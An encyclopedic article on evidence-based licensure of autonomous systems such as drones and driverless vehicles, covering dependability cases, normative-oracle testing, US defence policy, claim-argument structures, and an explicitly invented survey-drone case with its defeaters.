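# Evidence-based licensure of autonomous systems: dependability cases, their arguments and third-party confidence

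## What it means to license an autonomous system on evidence

Evidence-based licensure is a way for an outside authority to decide what an autonomous system, such as a driverless car or a self-piloting drone, may do. The developer states how the system will behave and in what conditions, gathers evidence, and argues that the evidence supports the statement. If the authority finds the argument good enough, it licenses the system to do stated tasks in stated conditions, and it can later widen, narrow or withdraw the licence. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit centre that works for the US government, proposed a scheme under this name in 2016, and the driverless-vehicle rules that regulators adopted in 2026 apply much of the same idea.

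*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) uses the driving licence to explain its proposal. A driving licence lets its holder drive certain types of vehicle on public roads for certain purposes. Motorcycles and buses need separate licences, and an ordinary licence does not allow its holder to run a commercial limousine service. The authority decides on a fairly small body of evidence, which may include the applicant's age, driver education, a road test pass and the record of any earlier licence. It grants the licence if it judges that this evidence gives enough assurance for the purpose at hand. The evidence does not prove that the applicant will drive safely, and the authority does not claim that it does.

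The comparison with a driving test is imperfect because the examiner already knows a great deal about people. After watching someone drive for half an hour, an examiner can assume that a driver who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will also stop for one in a blue coat. Nobody has that background knowledge about a new machine, which may fail where no human driver would. Its developer therefore has to supply far more evidence than a learner driver does and explain why that evidence applies to situations the machine has not yet encountered.

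### The basic terms

Tate and colleagues distinguish between certification and licensing, although people often use the terms interchangeably. In their usage, certifying means accepting that a particular claim about a system is true, while a licence to use the system is based on a collection of certified claims. Both usually apply only to particular tasks and settings.

Here, a system is autonomous when it chooses its own actions. The licensing authority needs assurance that an ordinary machine will carry out commands faithfully. For an autonomous system, it also needs assurance that the commands the system gives itself will be appropriate and timely. An adaptive system learns, so its response to the same inputs can change, and it may keep learning after the authority has licensed it. Tate and colleagues suspect that testing such systems may never end.

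The authority wants assurance that the system is dependable. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), written by an expert committee of the National Research Council in the United States, adopts an earlier definition of dependability as the "ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". The term covers safety, reliability, security and performance, which can conflict. For example, a car that never leaves the garage is very safe but useless. In the committee's view, a system that happens to work well is not dependable if nobody can produce evidence to justify trusting it.

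No system is dependable in every respect and everywhere, so a claim of dependability needs operating limits that state the tasks, places, weather, speeds and other conditions to which it applies. For road vehicles, engineers call these limits the operational design domain. Tate and colleagues imagine a reconnaissance drone that plans its own routes. High winds make it harder for the drone to hold its path and estimate its speed, which matters most among trees, buildings and utility poles. An authority might first license the drone for light winds over flat ground, then for either stronger winds or obstructed ground but not both, and finally for general use.

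A claim is a statement about how the system behaves within those limits. Evidence is anything that bears on the claim, such as test results, mathematical analysis, development records or experience in service. The argument is the reasoning that shows why the evidence supports the claim. The National Research Council committee gives the example of a device that emits radiation. The agreed goal is that the device must not harm people. The developer makes the narrower claim that the radiation will never exceed a given intensity, and argues for it by citing a mechanical interlock on the beam and extensive tests of that interlock. Without the argument, a reviewer would have to guess what the test results were meant to show.

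Most arguments also depend on domain assumptions, which are claims about the world outside the system. Software can switch a traffic light to red, but this prevents a collision only if drivers stop at red lights. The committee describes a protection system in an industrial plant that must fail no more than once in every thousand times it is needed, on the assumption that it will be needed at most ten times a year. That is about one failure a century. If it is needed a hundred times a year instead, it will fail about once a decade, although nothing in the system has changed. The committee advises taking such a system out of service, or protecting the plant by some other dependable means, until the developer has re-examined the case or gathered enough further evidence. It also wants developers to re-examine the evidence after any modification, since a local change can disrupt parts of the software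 that nobody touched.

A case consists of a claim, its evidence and its argument. A safety case argues that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular context (Despotou and Kelly, *Extending the Safety Case Concept to Address Dependability*). A dependability case makes the same kind of argument about any of the properties that dependability covers. If safety is the only property of interest, a dependability case is a safety case (Weinstock, Goodenough and Hudak, 2004, *Dependability Cases*). "Assurance case" is the general name for a structured argument from evidence to a claim, whatever the property. Usage varies slightly, and Tate and colleagues treat "dependability case" as the broadest term, but the difference matters little.

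### Why nobody can test every situation

Licensing an autonomous system requires arguments because testing it in every situation it could meet is impractical. Tate and colleagues list four obstacles to such testing, taken from a US Defense Department working group: the number of possible states, unpredictable surroundings, emergent behaviour, and communication between people and machines. All four also affect ordinary software, but autonomy and learning make them worse.

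Even tiny programs can have too many states to test exhaustively. A program with two 32-bit inputs has 2^64 possible input pairs, about 1.8 × 10^19, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all. If the program also keeps data from earlier runs, testers must cover sequences of inputs as well as single ones. Physical behaviour is mostly continuous, so engineers can test a steel beam under a few loads and infer how it will behave under the loads in between. Software lacks this continuity, and an untested value may send the program down a branch of code that no test ever reached. The National Research Council committee holds that even several years of use by millions of people cannot be assumed to cover the states of a complex system.

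Even if testers could test the system in every internal state, they would still have to reproduce the surroundings in which it will work. For an autonomous system, these may include other vehicles, adversaries, and people who change their behaviour in response to it. Engineers can model that uncertainty only to a limited extent, which Tate and colleagues regard as the main difference from testing traditional systems.

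Emergent behaviour arises from the interaction of parts, so tests of individual parts miss it. The committee describes a car design in which the airbags would go off if the driver pressed the brake while the radio was on and a rear window was moving. Engineers found the fault in simulation before any car needed a recall. Testing the radio, brakes and window separately would probably not have revealed it, and a sensible tester would not think to try that combination.

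People also add variation. If an aircraft is dependable only when its pilots act in a certain way, the committee counts the pilots as part of the system, so their training and the probability of human error belong in the analysis. The same applies to a drone that shares decisions with an operator. Testing it fully would require testing it with every operator, whether tired or fresh, attentive or distracted.

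The committee would still not regard any software as dependable without extensive testing, even software that someone had proved correct mathematically. But passing every test does not show how the software would behave in cases that nobody tested. To make claims about those cases, the developer needs other evidence and an explicit argument.

### Prescribed steps and stated goals

Regulators can set prescriptive or goal-based safety rules. Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001) illustrate the difference with a cliff in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*. A prescriptive rule requires the landowner to install a rail one metre high at the edge, which an inspector can check with a tape measure. A goal-based rule requires the landowner to prevent people from falling over. The landowner may choose a fence, a hedge or a guard, but has to convince the inspector that the choice works.

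The software counterpart of the rail is a mandatory procedure. Under DO-178, the guidelines for software on civil aircraft, developers of the most critical programs must run tests that show each condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself. The National Research Council committee complains that developers may follow such a standard and then declare their product dependable without direct evidence that it has the required properties. The committee is harsher about certification schemes that require stricter procedures for higher safety levels and imply that following the strictest will result in fewer than one failure in a billion hours, because it finds no scientific basis for such figures.

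Penny and colleagues, some of whom worked for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, add three objections to prescription. If a company meets every requirement and an accident still happens, the requirements and the regulator who wrote them get the blame, although the law holds the company responsible. Prescriptive rules are also based on past experience, so they may suit a new kind of product badly or even make it more dangerous. Finally, they fix best practice as it stood when they were written. The second objection seems the strongest for autonomous systems, because there is so little past experience on which to base rules.

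There is a serious case against replacing shared guidelines with assurance cases. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, observed that modern airliners are extraordinarily safe under guidelines of the DO-178 family, and that investigators had traced no serious incident to faulty software, though they had traced some to faulty requirements, which fall outside those guidelines. He conceded that nobody really knows why the guidelines work so well, but that is also a reason to be careful about replacing them. A whole industry scrutinises a shared standard, whereas perhaps only the developer and one regulator will read a case written for a single product, and people tend to look for evidence that confirms a conclusion they already favour. Rushby supports assurance cases, and to address this problem he proposes building most of them from templates that the wider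 community has reviewed.

Goals also leave open how much argument is enough. The British draft rule for air traffic software that Penny and colleagues describe sets five levels of rigour, based mainly on how critical the function is to safety, and requires a second, independent argument at the higher levels. This is more prescriptive than a goal alone. The survey *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation* found that purely goal-based or purely rule-based regimes are rare, since regulators tend to add guidance to their goals and exceptions to their rules.

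### Where the idea comes from

Safety cases developed in industries where a single accident can kill many people. Rushby traces them to British nuclear power, where engineers began writing them for plant designs in the 1950s, after the Windscale reactor accident of 1957, and where a 1965 law made them compulsory. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued more generally that those who create a risk are responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals. A chemical plant explosion that killed 28 people at Flixborough in 1974 and a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy led European governments to require safety reports from hazardous sites. Britain extended the approach to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988.

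These early cases were mostly long narratives. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American reactor design that relied on computers for functions including emergency shutdown. Engineers found no good way to fit software into a narrative, so they began to require an explicit argument linking the evidence to the goals. But in the 1990s, reviewers still had to annotate industrial safety cases to find the argument in the prose.

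The step from safety to dependability owes much to the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the US Defense Department. Its 2004 note, by Weinstock and colleagues, begins with the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. The engineers had reused software from Ariane 4 unchanged because it had worked well. Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory, a number grew too large for its allotted 16 bits, and the rocket destroyed itself. Unit tests missed the error because the requirements contained no trajectory data. Integration tests missed it because the engineers considered such tests expensive and the software reliable, and inspectors missed it because nobody had written down the assumptions. The note defines a dependability case as a structured argument, able to convince a sceptical reviewer, that a system meets its stated dependability requirements.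 A case for Ariane 5 would at least have required someone to state and defend the assumption that its trajectory resembled Ariane 4's.

Three years later the National Research Council committee turned this practice into a general recommendation for critical software. It made three demands:

- **Explicit claims.** The developer states which properties the system will have, what it assumes about the surroundings, and how dependable each property is, preferably in numbers. A railway might tolerate a signal that wrongly shows "stop" once in 10,000 hours, which only delays trains, but a wrong "go" only once in 100 million hours.
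- **Evidence.** The developer presents a dependability case that combines tests with analysis and is clear enough for outsiders to check. As a rule of thumb, the review should cost at most a tenth of what the case cost to build.
- **Expertise.** The developer may choose any method, but must know current best practice and depart from it only for good reason.

These rest on the committee's view that software is "guilty until proven innocent". The developer must convince the certifier or regulator that the software is dependable, and the regulator does not have to show that it is dangerous. The committee admitted that this rule has drawbacks. A developer can rarely build a convincing case once the product is finished, so the need for one shapes the design from the beginning and favours small, simple critical parts. Where the evidence would be too expensive, the developer has to settle for a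 less ambitious system or sometimes abandon the system altogether.

The committee had little evidence for this approach, as it more or less acknowledged. It complained that hardly anyone had reliable data on software failures or on which development methods and certification schemes prevent them. That is a good reason to distrust a standard that treats following a procedure as achieving the result, but dependability cases have just as little measured evidence behind them. Rushby (2008), a committee member, said openly in his briefing *Software For Dependable Systems* that the committee favoured goal-based cases "because they are founded on reason".

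## The 2016 proposal for evidence-based licensure

The National Research Council committee wrote its advice for critical software in general. Tate and colleagues applied it to machines that choose their own actions and may keep learning while in use. The US Air Force Research Laboratory commissioned their work, which appeared in 2016 as a twenty-page framework and a longer companion volume of technical appendices. The work is a proposal, and most of the machines in its examples are imaginary. Tate and colleagues say they cannot know in advance how to carry out every step or how hard the remaining work will be.

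### From certified claims to a licence

A developer starts with a broad claim and splits it into narrower ones that are easier to check. For a drone, the broad claim might be that it will not crash into obstacles, and a narrower claim might be that it can detect man-made structures in flight. The developer then collects evidence for each claim. Some of this evidence concerns how the developer built the system, and some concerns the system itself, including mathematically provable properties and behaviour observable in tests. Tate and colleagues also accept operating history in similar conditions, earlier certificates for related claims and possibly the developer's track record.

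The authority examines the case for each claim and certifies the claim if the case gives it enough confidence. One certificate is not enough for a licence, because an authority that has certified a drone's ability to detect buildings does not know whether it can steer around them or resist a hacker. Once the certified claims cover every aspect of dependability that matters for a mission, the authority can license that mission, in stated surroundings and under a stated plan for how people will use the system. The licence will often belong to a team, such as a drone and its operator. Tate and colleagues would like confidence to be a number where possible, but they give no formula or threshold for it.

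In the companion volume, Tate and colleagues work through part of this process for an autonomous truck. They begin with requirements for the whole vehicle and a way to measure each. To show that the truck stops at red lights, testers check that the brakes bring it to rest within a set distance of the light. To show that it delivers on time, they compare its predicted and actual arrival times. Tate and colleagues also list the conditions under which the results hold. The truck must stay on federal and state roads, and its tyre pressures must be between 50 and 60 psi. They then list the decisions the truck must make, such as whether the way is clear after a stop sign, and the components that contribute to each decision.

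Each component needs inputs of a certain quality from the others. In the truck example, the car detector has to find cars with 99.999 per cent reliability at 200 metres. The component that identifies through traffic needs that reliability at 190 metres and the one that tracks cars needs it at 150 metres, so the detector satisfies both. Listing these requirements lets a reviewer trace a claim about the whole truck down to tests of its parts.

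The figures are illustrations and are not derived from a tolerable accident rate. The stop sign detector in the same example may miss one sign in 100,000 at a distance of 50 metres. If each truck passed 50 stop signs a day, a fleet of 1,000 trucks would miss one at that distance about every two days.

### Scoring behaviour with normative oracles

Testers must tell good behaviour from bad, which is difficult when nobody has prescribed what the machine should do. In software testing, an oracle is a way to decide whether a program has passed a test. Tate and colleagues extend the idea to a normative oracle, an independent standard of good behaviour with a method for scoring the system against it.

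They compare its three parts to the parts of an exam. The answer key specifies desirable and undesirable behaviour, for example that a drone's air speed should stay within 3 per cent of its target. The grader is the method for comparing the drone's behaviour with that standard, in this case by measuring its speed and calculating the difference. The score is the result, which may be a pass or fail or a measure of how far the drone strayed from its target speed.

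An oracle can evaluate an action by its outcome, so it does not have to contain the best action in advance. For example, choosing a good path over rough ground is difficult, but it is easy to tell afterwards that a robot got stuck. This makes many oracles much easier to build than the systems they evaluate. However, an oracle that scores only outcomes cannot distinguish a good decision from a poor one that succeeded by luck.

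The companion volume uses a driverless car to show that some oracles are harder to write than others. At the highest level, the car must obey traffic laws and not cause accidents, whatever its design. At the lowest level, engineers already monitor details such as the voltage on a circuit. The middle level concerns good driving, such as whether the car waits too long before pulling away from a stop sign or brakes in a way that makes passengers uncomfortable. Tate and colleagues expect this level to be the hardest to write oracles for and the most useful for licensing. Its oracles test whether the engineers chose the right design, while those at the lowest level test whether they built it correctly. Some middle-level oracles may depend on the opinions of human experts, who may disagree about matters such as how long a car should wait, so the standard may not be fully objective.

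Oracles also give the authority a history of the system. Because the standard stays the same throughout development, testers can see whether the system is steadily improving. Under the 2016 proposal, a steadily improving system would be trusted more than one that had merely passed a final set of tests. Repairs would also count as evidence. Engineers probably understand why their system behaves as it does if a repair removes a fault and causes no new ones, but probably do not if repeated repairs fail. The proposal treats a graceful response to unexpected circumstances as much stronger evidence than success in a planned mission.

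These are sensible ways to use test results, but an improving trend is direct evidence only about the situations testers tried and the requirements someone had written down.

### The test framework

The proposed framework has three elements: a normative model, an embedded software testbed and the physical system. The normative model is the full set of oracles, written as executable code where possible. It describes how a good drone would behave, and does not simulate the drone or its surroundings. The testbed runs the drone's real code in a virtual or partly virtual environment, with simulated commanders, other machines and adversaries. People can also take part as operators or opponents. For the third element, testers run the same code on physical drones.

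The normative model can also stand in for parts that engineers have not yet built. If they have finished the route planner but not the vision software, the model could give the planner the description of the surroundings that good vision software would produce. As the engineers finish more parts, they replace the model's substitutes with the real parts, until the whole system runs in the testbed and then outdoors.

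Testing can therefore begin early, but the substitutes are idealised. Tate and colleagues do not intend the model to reproduce detailed sensing or real physics. A planner that works with perfect vision may fail with real cameras, so the early results support only narrow claims.

### Why testers want to see the reasoning

Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a vehicle that must not crash into trees. If the vehicle hits one, it may have failed to see the tree, failed to recognise it as a tree, or failed to understand that trees are impassable. It may also have planned a bad path around the tree, or chosen to hit it to avoid something worse. A tester who records only the crash cannot tell which of these happened, although they call for different repairs and the last may call for none. Tate therefore wants instruments that record the system's internal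 processing as well as its performance.

The same information matters when the vehicle does not crash. A vehicle that avoids every tree on a test course because it treats trees as impassable will probably avoid trees elsewhere, but it may not if it relied on the trunks being dark against pale ground. The scheme addresses untested situations mainly through this kind of evidence. In Tate's view, certifiers could be confident about those situations if the system "is consistently acting for the right reasons".

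But testers may be unable to find out the reasons. The tree example assumes that seeing, recognising and planning are separate steps with outputs that testers can read. A single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may have no such steps. In the companion volume, Tate and colleagues concede that the algorithms in some autonomous systems are neither transparent nor comprehensible, and they call this a fundamental challenge for licensing. They also discuss a proposal by Nguyen and colleagues (2009) to test how well an autonomous agent performs without examining the mechanism that makes it autonomous. Tate and colleagues reply that testers must assess the decision-making as well as the decisions. They are right that test performance alone doesn't show how the agent will behave in untested cases. But their own argument about those cases is much weaker if nobody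 can read the system's reasoning.

Another problem arises when developers build an oracle into the product to let it monitor and correct itself. The oracle then becomes part of what testers have to judge, so they need a new oracle outside the product. Tate and colleagues illustrate this with a fault in the Boeing 787's ADS-B equipment, which broadcasts the aircraft's position. An oracle checked whether the boundaries of data packets were correctly aligned. The developers built this check into a routine for handling misaligned packets, but set no standard for the routine and did not monitor it during tests. As a result, they did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover. An external oracle could have measured both.

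### Widening a licence step by step

An authority can extend a licence in stages. Once the reconnaissance drone from the previous section has a licence for light wind over flat ground, the developer can argue separately for strong wind over flat ground, where there is little to hit, and for obstructed ground in light wind, where the drone can hold its path. The authority can grant either extension first.

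The two extensions together do not justify flying in strong wind among obstacles, because obstacles require the drone to hold its path precisely and strong wind prevents it from doing so. A general licence therefore needs evidence about that combination. The number of combinations grows quickly, and ten conditions with two levels each would produce 1,024. A developer cannot test them all thoroughly, so it has to justify its claims about which conditions affect each other.

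A narrow licence may still be worth having. Tate and colleagues describe another drone that its developers eventually want to use day and night, in all weathers and with several sensors. An authority might first license it only for daytime imaging in fair weather and low wind. If the drone is useful enough within those limits, the armed forces could put it into service and use the operating data to support a wider licence. Tate and colleagues leave open how much failure-free operation would be enough.

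The companion volume compares this to the rules for new drivers in Maryland. For the first 151 days, they may not carry passengers under 18 from outside their immediate family without a qualified driver supervising. Their driving is also restricted between midnight and 5 a.m., and an accident or traffic offence restarts their 18-month provisional period. Tate and colleagues point out that such rules developed over a long time, as people observed many teenage drivers. Nobody had comparable experience of autonomous systems in 2016, so whoever sets the stages for a new machine also has to justify them.

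One way to widen a licence would be to give the machine control gradually, from remote operation to full autonomy. Tate and colleagues hope that experience in easier modes will support licences for more complex ones. They also observe that people and machines exchange the most information when they share control, which makes these intermediate modes the hardest to validate. A partly autonomous system may therefore need a stronger case for its teamwork than a fully autonomous one.

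### Renewing a licence after changes or learning

Any change to the system can undermine the arguments for its licence. If its requirements change during development, engineers have to update the system and then re-license it. They need regression tests, which check that whatever worked before still works.

A learning system can change without an engineer modifying it. The companion volume describes a hypothetical autonomous aircraft whose brakes overheat when it lands. The next time, it approaches more slowly, brakes more gently and uses more of the runway. This may solve the brake problem, but if the authority licensed the aircraft assuming it would stop within the original distance, that assumption may now be false. An adversary could also exploit learning by teaching a system bad habits while little is at stake and taking advantage of them later.

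Tate and colleagues would therefore repeat the tests at regular intervals, after particular events, or both. If a monitor found the system's decisions increasingly departing from the oracles, the owner could recall the unit. The new licence might be wider or narrower than the old one. If it was narrower, engineers might be able to reset the system to its original state. The authority could also limit how much the system may learn and where it may use what it has learned. Even so, two machines that left the factory identical may learn different things, so the authority could not assume that tests of one still applied to the other.

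### The gaps the authors admit

The scheme would be much cheaper if developers could reuse certificates for individual modules, but Tate and colleagues do not know how to combine them reliably. In the companion volume, they describe a delivery drone with one licensed module that finds its position and another that plans routes along major roads, avoiding fixed obstacles such as trees and wires. The drone may still hit a moving car even if both modules work as certified, because neither certificate covers moving obstacles. In simpler cases, the narrowest limit should apply to the whole system. If a truck's navigation works on any terrain but its drivetrain needs smooth tarmac, its licence should cover only smooth tarmac. Tate and colleagues found few concrete methods for combining module licences, even in safety research, which they considered the most advanced area.

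Turning requirements into testable statements is also difficult. According to the 2016 proposal, current practice rarely produces requirements that are complete and unambiguous enough for software to generate test oracles from them. Engineers can fairly easily write a test for stopping at a red light, but a test for considerate driving is much harder to write. If an authority accepts a poor substitute for that test, it may license a car that drives badly despite a good score.

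The testbed also needs checking, because its oracles, simulations and human interfaces can contain mistakes, as can the dependability cases. A faulty oracle could pass the same bad behaviour at every stage of development. Tate and colleagues recommend test tools that several projects can reuse. Reuse would spread the work of checking them across projects, but a flaw in a shared tool would affect every system that relied on it.

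The 2016 proposal concluded that testing had not yet advanced enough to support fielding autonomous systems that can learn. It also said little about who should issue the licences. Tate later suggested that existing defence bodies, such as the Joint Weapon and Laser Safety Working Group, already act essentially as certifiers, although their work is poorly integrated with system development. These bodies belong to the defence establishment that buys and uses the systems, so their approval would not count as third-party approval.

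### What the US Department of Defense has adopted

The Department of Defense now has rules and guidance specifically for autonomous systems, and some of them overlap with the 2016 proposal. Its main policy is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego's summary, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), says the directive's procedures are meant to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within geographical limits, allow people to terminate their operation and withstand manipulation by an adversary. Tate and colleagues would recognise these as dependability claims and operating limits. But the directive covers only weapon systems, and it assigns responsibilities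 within the department, so the department still judges the weapons it buys and uses.

The Department of Defense later issued more detailed guidance. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February 2025 and a guidebook on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) that September. According to CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre, the manuals set out what testers must do and the guidebooks explain how to do it.

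A software instruction that took effect in September 2026 comes close to the scheme's demand for development evidence. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Developers must also record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they used in a "software evidence package". The package could supply evidence for a dependability case, but the case would still need a claim and an argument.

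The department is also under pressure to approve systems faster. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered it to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, a schedule that CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, how the department would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and it is unclear whether the department met the September deadline. There is a case for changing some test rules, because uncrewed systems pose different risks to human life from crewed ones, and CNAS (2025), a think tank, recommended that safety policies for tests reflect this difference.

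It is also unclear whether any authority has licensed a system the way Tate and colleagues proposed. When Tate described the approach in 2019, he called it the "best hope" for fielding dependable autonomous systems on a reasonable timescale, but named no system that had received such a licence.

A 2026 memorandum on counter-drone systems uses some of the same methods. According to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the department's announcement as reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, officials should reuse relevant test data and grant conditional or temporary approvals when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable. They should not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This approach resembles a limited licence that the authority reconsiders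 after changes.

The memorandum places the burden of explanation on officials, who must give a written rationale if they refuse a request. If they do not act within 30 days, the applicant notifies the office of the secretary. Under the 2016 scheme for evidence-based licensure, the developer would have to justify an approval, and a delay would mean only that the case was not yet good enough. The memorandum also covers counter-drone systems that are not autonomous.

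## How a dependability argument is built and challenged

A developer supports a broad claim, such as that a drone will never hurt anyone, by dividing it into narrower and narrower subclaims until a test, calculation or inspection can support each one. The result is a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. A reviewer can look down from any claim to see what supports it, or up from a test report to see why the developer included it.

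Engineers usually draw the tree in one of two notations that emerged in the 1990s. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has a symbol for each element in its name. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) calls a claim a goal, an argument a strategy and an item of evidence a solution, and adds symbols for context and justifications. The choice of notation matters less than what the lines between the boxes mean. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) points out that in some early interpretations a line showed only how the developer had divided up the case. In modern ones, it means that the lower claims together either guarantee the upper claim or make it likely.

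### Software, assumptions and effects in the world

Software controls only its own outputs, so it can turn a traffic light red but cannot make drivers stop. The National Research Council committee therefore distinguishes a requirement, which is the effect people want, from a specification, which describes what the software does at its inputs and outputs. A radiotherapy machine must not give a patient too much radiation, but its software only exchanges signals with the equipment and the operator. Delivering the right dose also depends on the equipment carrying out commands, the patient lying still and the staff putting the right patient on the bed.

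The developer has to show that the software meets its specification, that the domain assumptions are true, and that the two together produce the required effect. Computers can in principle check the software against its specification. The committee wants experts in the field to review the assumptions, because a computer can't check, for example, whether patients lie still.

The committee's example of what can go wrong is an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy winds in September 1993. To prevent reverse thrust in the air, the software disabled it unless both the left and right landing gears were compressed. The aircraft aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available, overran the runway and hit an embankment. One pilot died, and by the committee's count more than 50 people were seriously injured.

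The software had met its specification, but the requirement was that it should disable reverse thrust only when the aircraft was in the air. For the specification to satisfy the requirement, the designers had to assume that if either landing gear was uncompressed, the aircraft must be in the air. The assumption was false at Warsaw, where the aircraft was on the runway with one landing gear still uncompressed.

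The committee suggests that a dependability case might have exposed this assumption. That is plausible, though such an assumption is much easier to notice after an accident. The official report noted the software's deficiencies but attributed the accident to the crew, who had not aborted the landing.

*Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) adds a claim, that the written requirements capture what the customer wants. DO-178C, the current version of the civil aircraft guidelines, covers neither this claim nor the truth of the domain assumptions. In principle, a developer could meet all 71 of its objectives for the most critical software and still rely on a false assumption about landing gear.

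### An illustrative case for a survey drone

This example and its figures are invented. A drone photographs a large fenced field from a height of 40 metres. Its developer wants a licence for daylight flights in light wind over flat terrain, and claims that within these limits the drone will not strike a person. A real dependability case would also state a tolerable failure rate.

The drone carries a small safety unit, separate from its survey computer. The unit stops the motors if the drone exceeds 8 metres a second, climbs above 40 metres, or comes within 60 metres of the field's edge or of any person. Stopping the motors will probably wreck the drone, but it makes the argument much simpler. The operator launches and lands the drone from outside the field.

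Everyone is either outside the field or inside it, so the developer can argue about these two groups separately without leaving anyone out. People outside are safe if the motors stop at least 60 metres from the edge, and people inside if the motors stop at least 60 metres from them. Both arguments depend on a calculation of how much the gap can close while the drone falls. A drone that loses power at a height of 40 metres falls for about 2.9 seconds. If it is moving at 8 metres a second towards someone sprinting towards it at the same speed, the gap closes by about 46 metres. That leaves 14 metres to allow for position errors, air resistance and the unit's reaction time.

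| Subclaim | Evidence | Domain assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The motors stop if the drone breaks its speed or height limit or comes within 60 metres of the field's edge. | Mathematical proof of the unit's program; test flights that deliberately break each limit | The stored map matches the real fence, and satellite positions are accurate to 3 metres. |
| The motors stop if the drone comes within 60 metres of a person in the field. | Daylight tests of whether the camera detects people and the unit responds in time | Nothing in the field hides a person from the camera. |
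| A drone whose motors stop 60 metres from a person cannot reach that person. | The calculation above; drop tests with weighted drones | The ground is flat, nobody moves faster than 8 metres a second, and the wind at 40 metres is no stronger than the wind the operator measures on the ground. |
| The survey computer cannot interfere with the safety unit. | Inspection showing separate processors with no shared memory | Maintenance staff fit only the approved hardware. |

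The subclaim about interference follows another of the National Research Council committee's recommendations, that developers show that a claim depends on only certain components. This is easiest when those components are physically separate. Once the developer has shown this, it can change the survey software without proving the safety unit correct again.

The case also shows why the licence needs its limits. If the ground dropped by another 40 metres, the drone would fall for about 4 seconds and the gap between it and a person could close by 65 metres, so it could hit someone who had been 60 metres away. A licence for hilly ground would need a larger distance or a different argument.

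### Three defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim may be false, evidence may be misleading or a step in the argument may be invalid. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) complain that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work." A useful defeater explains how the failure would happen, so that the developer can address it.

One of their examples concerns a small drone that meets unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. The survey drone has the same problem. Its operator measures the wind on the ground, but a stronger wind at 40 metres could carry the falling drone faster than the calculation allows. The developer therefore changes the design so that the drone estimates the wind from how far it has to tilt to hold its position, and returns to land when the estimate reaches 4 metres a second, below the licensed limit of 5. Flights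 beside a mast fitted with wind gauges provide evidence that the estimate is accurate. The developer no longer has to assume that the wind is the same at both heights, and the licence keeps its original limits.

Glare is harder to deal with. When the sun is low, it may dazzle the camera, which could then miss a person. Gohar and colleagues describe a drone whose software keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but the survey drone can't do this because its camera is fixed. Its developer therefore accepts a narrower licence, which allows flights only when the sun is at least 25 degrees above the horizon. In London, this rules out all flights from early November to early February, when the sun stays below that height all day.

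The last defeater concerns the evidence. A reviewer notices that everyone in the camera tests was standing and wearing an orange safety vest, so the tests are weak evidence that the camera would detect someone in a green jacket lying in the grass. The developer runs new tests and finds that the camera sometimes misses people lying down. The developer cannot fix this soon, so it proposes two more conditions for the licence: the grass must be short, and the operator must search the field and lock the gate before each flight.

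Bloomfield and Rushby would call the problem with the vests an undercutting defeater, because it weakens the evidence without showing that the claim is false. The new tests produced a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that contradicts the claim.

Some doubt remains even with the extra conditions, since someone might climb the fence after the search and lie down. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a developer using Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, can refute such a doubt, reduce it, or ask the authority to accept what is left as a residual risk. If the doubt is significant and the developer can do none of these, the case has failed. For the survey drone, the authority would have to decide whether a hidden trespasser is unlikely enough for it to accept the risk.

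### Finding and recording defeaters

Developers have no standard way to search for defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar and Hunter, 2025) sorts known examples into seven broad categories that reviewers could use as a starting point. These examples come from past problems, so they may not include those that a new kind of machine creates.

Gohar and colleagues focus on what happens after someone finds a defeater. They reviewed 46 papers and designed a card that records what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, how the developer has responded, and whether it is open, mitigated or residual. This record matters most when the original engineers have left, or when a change to the system revives an old doubt.

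One example is a drone that combines radio reports, radar and camera images to detect other aircraft. The developer had argued that several sensors are more reliable than one. But if individual sensors are miscalibrated, combining them can amplify their shared errors. The system may then alternate between avoiding an object and ignoring it. According to the card, the drone took evasive action late in two of eight test flights.

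The card also shows that a tidy record can contain a weak answer. The defeater may arise from radar clutter or partly hidden objects, but the main remedy, keeping the camera away from the sun, addresses neither cause. The card does list the defeater as open and records that the drone could still miss an aircraft. Gohar and colleagues have not yet studied how well other people use the cards. They also warn that a developer could make the case look stronger by recording many minor defeaters and leaving out the serious ones.

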